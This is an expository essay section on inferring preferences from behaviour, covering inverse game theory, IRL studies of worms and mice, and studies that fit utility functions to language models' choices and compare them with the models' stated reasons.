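*Inverse game theory* infers players' payoffs from how they play, usually by assuming they are in equilibrium. Multi-agent IRL does the same for reward functions. To any one player, the others are part of the environment, so her beliefs about them play the same role as the traveller's beliefs about the bus. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, so assuming one amounts to assuming that the players are right about each other, much as assuming rational expectations means assuming that agents are right about the world.

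This supplies the missing q in the stag hunt, but it doesn't always help. If both hunters always hunt hare, each correctly expects the other not to join in, so q is 0 and v could be anything.

If each hunts stag 60% of the time, they must be indifferent between the two animals, so 0.6v = 3 and v is 5. If each hunts stag 80% of the time, v is only 3.75. More frequent stag hunting therefore implies that the stag is worth less, because a hunter who is more confident of finding a partner needs a smaller prize to be indifferent. An observer who treated each hunter as a lone agent with a fixed chance of success would conclude that the stag is worth more. The inferred values also depend on the type of equilibrium assumed. If the hunters are Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1, the same two percentages imply values of about 5.7 and 5.5.

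Many different games can have the same equilibrium, so assuming that players are in equilibrium doesn't reveal their motives. Suppose Adam and Eve both always play Hawk. The equilibrium assumption implies only that, for each of them, Hawk is at least as good as Dove against an opponent who plays Hawk. They may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would take advantage of a partner who played Dove. They may instead be in a stag hunt where "Hawk" means hunting hare, and each would cooperate if they trusted the other. They could even both be indifferent between all the outcomes.

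### Choosing what to observe

Recent work on IRL in games has mostly tried to describe the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) instead examines when an observer can learn enough about another player's reward to choose her own strategy well. They study *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. In their main example, rangers decide how to patrol a wildlife reserve and a poacher decides where to hunt.

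Suppose the reserve has a northern and a southern half. The poacher gets 1 more unit of utility from hunting in the north than in the south, and he loses f if he is in the same half as the rangers. He knows how often they patrol each half, and he is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1. If the rangers split their time equally, the risk is the same in both halves and doesn't affect his choice. He goes north 73% of the time whatever the value of f, so the rangers can't learn f however long they watch him.

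If the rangers assume that f is 0, they will patrol only the north and expect to be in the right half 73% of the time. If f is really 5, he will move south and they will be in the right half only 2% of the time. If they had kept splitting their time equally, they would have been in the right half 50% of the time, and even the best possible patrol would raise that to only about 51%.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that this can happen however much data the leader has. In some games, no method that observes the follower's response to a single fixed strategy can guarantee that the leader will do well. They assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that he chooses by the softmax formula. If he has n actions, his response to one strategy gives n − 1 equations for the d weights, so the leader can't recover the weights exactly if n − 1 is less than d. In the example,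 the follower has two places to hunt, which gives one equation for two unknown weights.

The solution is to vary the patrols. If the rangers spend 80% of their time in the north, the poacher's preference for the north becomes 1 − 0.6f. He still goes there 73% of the time if f is 0, but only 12% of the time if f is 5. The method that Bergerault and colleagues propose does this systematically:

1. Try a set of strategies planned in advance to give a rough idea of the follower's reward.
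2. Find the weights that make his responses so far most probable.
3. Choose the strategy whose response should reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain, giving priority to those that affect how he would respond.
4. Observe his response, update the weights and repeat.

The leader's expected loss from using the estimated reward instead of the true one then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it. No method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method did about as well as or better than the alternatives, including some that could observe play from a known equilibrium.

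The leader may still not have recovered the follower's reward exactly. The poacher might hate having rangers in the north, wherever he is. Like the traveller's liking for sunshine, this would never affect his choices, so no patrol could reveal it. The rangers don't need to know about it, because they only need a reward that predicts how he will respond to them, which is the second sense of "capturing" motivation. But someone who wanted to know how the patrols affected his welfare would be missing something important.

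The guarantees cover only games in which each round is a single choice, and Bergerault and colleagues describe games that unfold over time as an open problem. The guarantees also depend on the follower doing what is best for him in each round. A poacher who realised that the rangers were studying him might instead ignore their patrols for a few weeks, at some risk to himself, so that they would conclude he wasn't afraid of them and leave the south unguarded.

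## Checking inferred preferences against other evidence in animals and language models

Rangers who see only a poacher's movements can't easily tell whether he is bluffing. Other evidence, such as a recording of his heartbeat when a patrol passes, would help. Researchers who study animals can often get such evidence by withholding food, destroying particular neurons or recording brain activity, and then check whether it fits the inferred reward. Language models allow even closer inspection, because anyone with a copy of a model can read and change every number inside it.

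### Hungry worms and thirsty mice

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied IRL to the roundworm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C, some with plenty of food and some with none, then put both groups on a plate that had no food and was warmer at one end. The fed worms gathered near 20°C, while the starved ones avoided it.

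The behavioural model assumes that a worm left to itself drifts on in roughly the direction it is already going, and that steering away from this drift has a cost. If P(s′|s) is the probability that drifting takes the worm from state s to state s′, and v(s′) is the value of s′, then

probability of going from s to s′ ∝ P(s′|s) · exp(v(s′))

If drift alone would make two next states equally likely, but one has a value higher by 1, the worm goes there 73% of the time. Researchers can therefore work out the values by comparing the worms' real movements with drift, then use the values to calculate a reward for each state. Potential shaping can't produce rival answers here, but only because the model assumes that the reward depends on the state alone, that the worm doesn't discount the future, and that the researchers have described its drift correctly.

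A worm's state consisted of the temperature and how fast it was changing. For fed worms, the most valuable state was a steady 20°C, and they favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it. For starved worms, 20°C was less valuable than the temperatures around it, and the value of a state did not depend on the rate of change in this way. IRL helped to show how fed worms reach 20°C, though it wasn't needed to find out that they head there. A model that included the rate of change predicted the fed worms' next movements better than one based on temperature alone.

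The researchers then used worms that lacked particular neurons. Earlier recordings had shown that AFD neurons respond to changes in temperature. In worms without them, the inferred function no longer showed a preference for warming or cooling, while removing another type of temperature-sensing neuron made little difference. This physiological evidence supports the inference but is not quite independent of it, since Yamaguchi and colleagues had included the rate of temperature change because of what they knew about AFD.

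The worms without AFD neurons also moved towards the cold, so the method assigned higher values to colder states. These worms may have come to prefer the cold, but Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that losing these neurons may stop a worm from telling whether a rise or a fall in temperature is favourable. If so, the higher values reflect sensory damage rather than a changed preference.

The feeding experiment is similarly ambiguous, because a fed worm may like 20°C for its own sake or may have learned that food is found at that temperature. Yamaguchi and colleagues favour the second explanation, but a reward function over temperatures can't separate the two. Keeping fed worms at 20°C without food for a while might help distinguish them, because the worms should lose interest in that temperature only if they were looking for food.

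More recent methods account for animals switching between goals. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used recordings of ten water-deprived mice exploring a dark maze for seven hours. One of the maze's 127 locations supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. When they allowed three reward functions, they recovered one that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one with no clear destination, which they called exploration. Their method also predicted unseen stretches of behaviour better than an earlier method did.

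The first of these goals fits the experiment, which gave the mice good reason to be thirsty. But the researchers named the goals themselves, and they set the number at three partly because the maze offered only two obvious activities. Comparing thirsty mice with mice that are not thirsty is a better check. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, analysed ten water-deprived mice and ten with free access to water, and recovered goals that they labelled "thirsty" and "tired" in the deprived group.

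Researchers also test these methods on simulated agents whose goals they have chosen. Sheng and colleagues programmed one to head for a corner of a small grid, and each barrier it met added 15 percentage points to its chance of turning back, up to a maximum of 90%. The recovered values closely matched the real ones under both goals, and the inferred switches between goals followed the agent's hidden count of barriers. This is good evidence that the method works on an agent with two fixed goals when the observer allows for exactly two, but a mouse may not be such an agent.

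The most direct physiological check compares inferred rewards with dopamine. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) inferred a range of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number, because dopamine signals vary considerably even when an animal repeats the same action. Across 159 sequences of behaviour from freely moving mice, the average inferred reward correlated at about 0.3 with the average measured from dopamine, so one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

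Noisy recordings could explain part of the shortfall. It is also unclear how close the match should be. Many neuroscientists think dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected, so a fully expected reward might produce little signal however much the animal wanted it. And if Berridge and Robinson are right that dopamine produces "wanting", even a perfect match would not show how much the mice enjoyed themselves.

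### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Researchers can ask a language model to compare thousands of outcomes on almost any subject. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes for *Utility Engineering*, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented these in pairs to 18 open-source and five proprietary models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B".

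There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers started with random pairs and then concentrated on those that seemed close or that involved outcomes they had seldom tested. They normally asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders, then calculated the share of answers that favoured each outcome.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve, with its own mean μ and variance σ². The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

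P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both variances are 2, this falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%. As with a Boltzmann-rational agent, the numbers measure preferences only in units of the model's own inconsistency.

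Fitting utilities also tests whether preferences are consistent, because no set of mean utilities can reproduce strong preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair and stuck to the result would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. In the largest language models, less than 1% of these groups formed cycles. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices on unseen pairs more accurately.

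Mazeika and colleagues looked for other signs of utility maximisation. The utility a model gave to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes in more capable models. The researchers also wrote 20 scenarios in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good result. In more capable models, the utilities of starting points and results were related more like the values of states in a Markov decision process. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as a lower chance of promotion after hard work.

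### From coherent choices to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that the models do more than repeat biases from their training data. Their evidence for coherence is strong, but a coherent ranking doesn't necessarily reflect what motivates a model. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned which ones people usually say they prefer, without this knowledge affecting what it does elsewhere.

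Some of their own results suggest how this could happen. GPT-4o, choosing between $1,000 now and larger sums later, discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to do. Since GPT-4o doesn't spend money or wait months for a payment, it probably learned this pattern from human writing. In another test, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump. The same model can hardly hold all these politicians' values, so the method can recover the ranking of a character the model is playing.

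A defender can reply that people also get their values from others, and that a helpful assistant which always played the same role would have stable preferences for practical purposes. This is reasonable, and Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence of such stability. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages of computer code. But all these tests used the same kind of question.

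The most direct evidence that the utilities guide other behaviour comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore successfully predict many answers of a different kind, but leave many others unexplained. These questions also test only what a model says it would do, rather than how it acts.

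"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but this rate needs careful interpretation. It comes from fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then finding the numbers of people at which the two utilities are equal. The logarithm turns moderate differences in utility into dramatic exchange rates. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of only 2.3 in b produces a rate of ten to one, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o might also deny, if asked directly, that it valued one country's people above another's. An observer would then have to decide whether the comparisons or the denial is better evidence of what it would do.

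All the models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier. Autenrieth (2026) used the same method in *How AI Systems Think About Education* to study the views on teaching of a newer model, GPT-5.1. He wrote 144 scenarios and had the model compare every pair ten times, for a total of 102,960 queries. Its answers were transitive in 99.78% of the sampled groups of three scenarios, and a fitted utility function matched 92.79% of its preferences.

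This suggests that coherence isn't limited to the older models, but the scenarios made it fairly easy to achieve. For each of 48 principles of good teaching, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that went against it. A model that could recognise good teaching would rank many of the pairs of scenarios consistently, whether or not it cared about pupils.

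### When a model doesn't have to choose

A forced-choice test records a preference even when the subject has none. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear favourite, they often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". They interpret this as how the models express indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options turns these answers into a 50–50 split and makes the utility model fit much better.

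But averaging would remove a habit of picking one letter without showing why the model had it. The model might be indifferent between the outcomes or unable to compare them, like the woman choosing between democracy and material security. Adding $100 to one outcome, as in her case, would help to tell these apart, because a model that can't compare the outcomes might still pick the same letter.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested what happens when models can decline to choose. They asked 24 models, including versions of Llama, Claude, Gemma and Qwen, to compare 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, and called the answers stated preferences. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflicted, and treated their choices as revealed preferences. For each model, they compared the two rankings of the values using Spearman's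 rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

In some versions of the test, a model could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended on the situation. This changed the results dramatically:

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
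| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could answer neutrally, they did so in between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons. Removing these weak preferences made the ranking much better at predicting forced choices in the dilemmas. The correlation was also higher for more capable models in this version, though not in the other two.

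The low figures in the last row mostly mean that many models don't reveal a full ranking of their values in these dilemmas unless forced to choose, not that they abandon their values when free to stay neutral. Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings. If a model is neutral in 95% of the dilemmas, only 150 choices remain from which to rank 16 values, and a ranking based on so little evidence may not correlate with anything.

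This weakens the case that language models have complete preferences, but it doesn't refute the findings in *Utility Engineering*. Abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness are harder to compare than a kayak and $10, and a sensible person would often say "it depends" too. Still, it means that when "A" and "B" are the only replies allowed, a high rate of decisive answers is poor evidence that a model has a preference between every two outcomes.

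Mahajan and colleagues also came closer to testing whether a model's stated ranking causes its choices. They put each model's own ranking into its instructions and gave it the dilemmas again. If the ranking already governed the model's choices, repeating it should have made little difference. If the model had merely failed to apply the ranking, the reminder should have brought its choices closer to it. Agreement between ranking and choices improved modestly for a few models and fell for many, including all the Claude models. The extra instructions may have distracted the models, but the result doesn't support the idea that the stated ranking produces the choices.

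In an earlier study, *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found large gaps between the general principles that language models favoured and their choices in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete versions, and gave them to models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Between the general question and the concrete cases, the share of answers in line with a principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's answers changed completely.

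Not all of these numbers measure inconsistency. One general question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the concrete version the model is Peter and has to choose between Veronica and Flora. A model can believe that people in general have a preference without sharing it. Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while a concrete version involves sacrificing two. Someone who accepts the first and rejects the second may have a limit on how many lives they would sacrifice. Sen's objection to judging consistency from choices alone applies here too.

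Gu and colleagues show that an observer can't safely predict a model's particular choices from its answer to a general question. But their concrete cases, like Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas, are hypothetical, so an economist would call all these answers stated preferences. The gap between a model's general and particular answers may therefore differ from the gap between what it says and what it does when it can act.

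### Reasons that models give for their choices

Language models, like people, can answer when asked why they made a choice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared such answers with the reasons they inferred from the models' behaviour. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. For every model, setting and subject, the researchers fitted weights to 4,800 answers and used them to predict 1,200 others. Each attribute contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the options, and the softmax formula turns the total into a probability of choosing A. With made-up weights, one choice between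 drugs might look like this:

| Attribute | A's advantage in levels | Weight | Contribution to choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Safety | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adherence | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Durability | −2 | 1.2 | −2.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, so the model should choose A 75% of the time. Freedman and Toni would call efficacy the driver of this choice, because it contributes most to the predicted option, even though safety has the largest weight.

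Overall, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute that a model named as most important matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policy. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named it, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

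The two headline figures aren't directly comparable. The driver always favours the option that the weights predict, but the weights predict the wrong option about a fifth of the time. In those cases, a model that names an attribute favouring its choice can't match the driver, so a model that always named such attributes could score at most about 80%. But guessing would do fairly well, since often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. Some mismatches could also be close calls. In the example, a model that named safety would count as wrong, although safety contributed nearly as much as efficacy.

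The study shows that a simple weighted sum can predict a model's choices while leaving the model's reasons uncertain. Where the weights and the model's own explanation disagree, either could be mistaken. The researchers describe the weights as a reconstruction and don't claim that they show what actually happened inside the model, and the model's explanation is one more piece of behaviour. They conclude that the models have "superficial" beliefs, a term from the philosophical view that believing something is a matter of stable outward patterns. The evidence would fit Guala's account of preferences as dispositions equally well.

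### Looking for preferences inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also examined the hidden states of their models, which are long lists of numbers that the models computed as they processed a description of each outcome. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the fitted utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

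The hidden states therefore contain information about how the model will rank an outcome, which behaviour alone could not show. But the model may not use this information in the way the probe does. Hidden states also represent other things about a text, such as whether it describes something pleasant, and a probe could use pleasantness to predict the model's choices even if some other process produced those choices. To show that the represented utility causes the choices, researchers would need to change it and see whether the choices change to match.

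Training can change many of a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,196 comparisons to match the choices of an assembly of American citizens simulated by a larger Llama model. On another 2,550 comparisons kept for testing, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The test comparisons used the same 373 outcomes as the training comparisons, so they mainly tested new pairings of familiar outcomes, although the model's political preferences also became less one-sided.

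In this experiment, the researchers knew what preferences they were trying to produce, which is never true of an animal. But the resulting motive may differ from the target of training. The model may have come to value what the assembly values, or it may have learned which answer to give when asked to compare two outcomes. An IRL method that recovered the assembly's ranking from the model's answers would correctly identify the target of training but could still be wrong about what motivates the model.

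When asked open questions, the model named the option with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities, but it also means that the new utilities usually didn't predict what the model said it would choose. Larger models might do better, as they did before any retraining.

Retraining is also an imprecise way to look for a cause, since it changes weights throughout the model. A more precise experiment would alter only the part of the hidden state that a probe identifies as the utility of, say, the kayak. If this utility motivates the model's choices, raising it should make the model choose the kayak more often against every alternative and mention it more often in open answers, without changing its other preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that future work explore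 direct changes to internal representations.

Even a successful experiment of this kind would not show by itself that a preference had changed. The worms without AFD neurons headed for the cold, perhaps because they had lost a sense rather than come to prefer the cold. A change inside a language model might likewise make it choose the kayak by raising its estimate of how useful kayaks are. The researchers would have to check that the model's beliefs about kayaks had stayed the same before concluding that they had changed how much it wants one.
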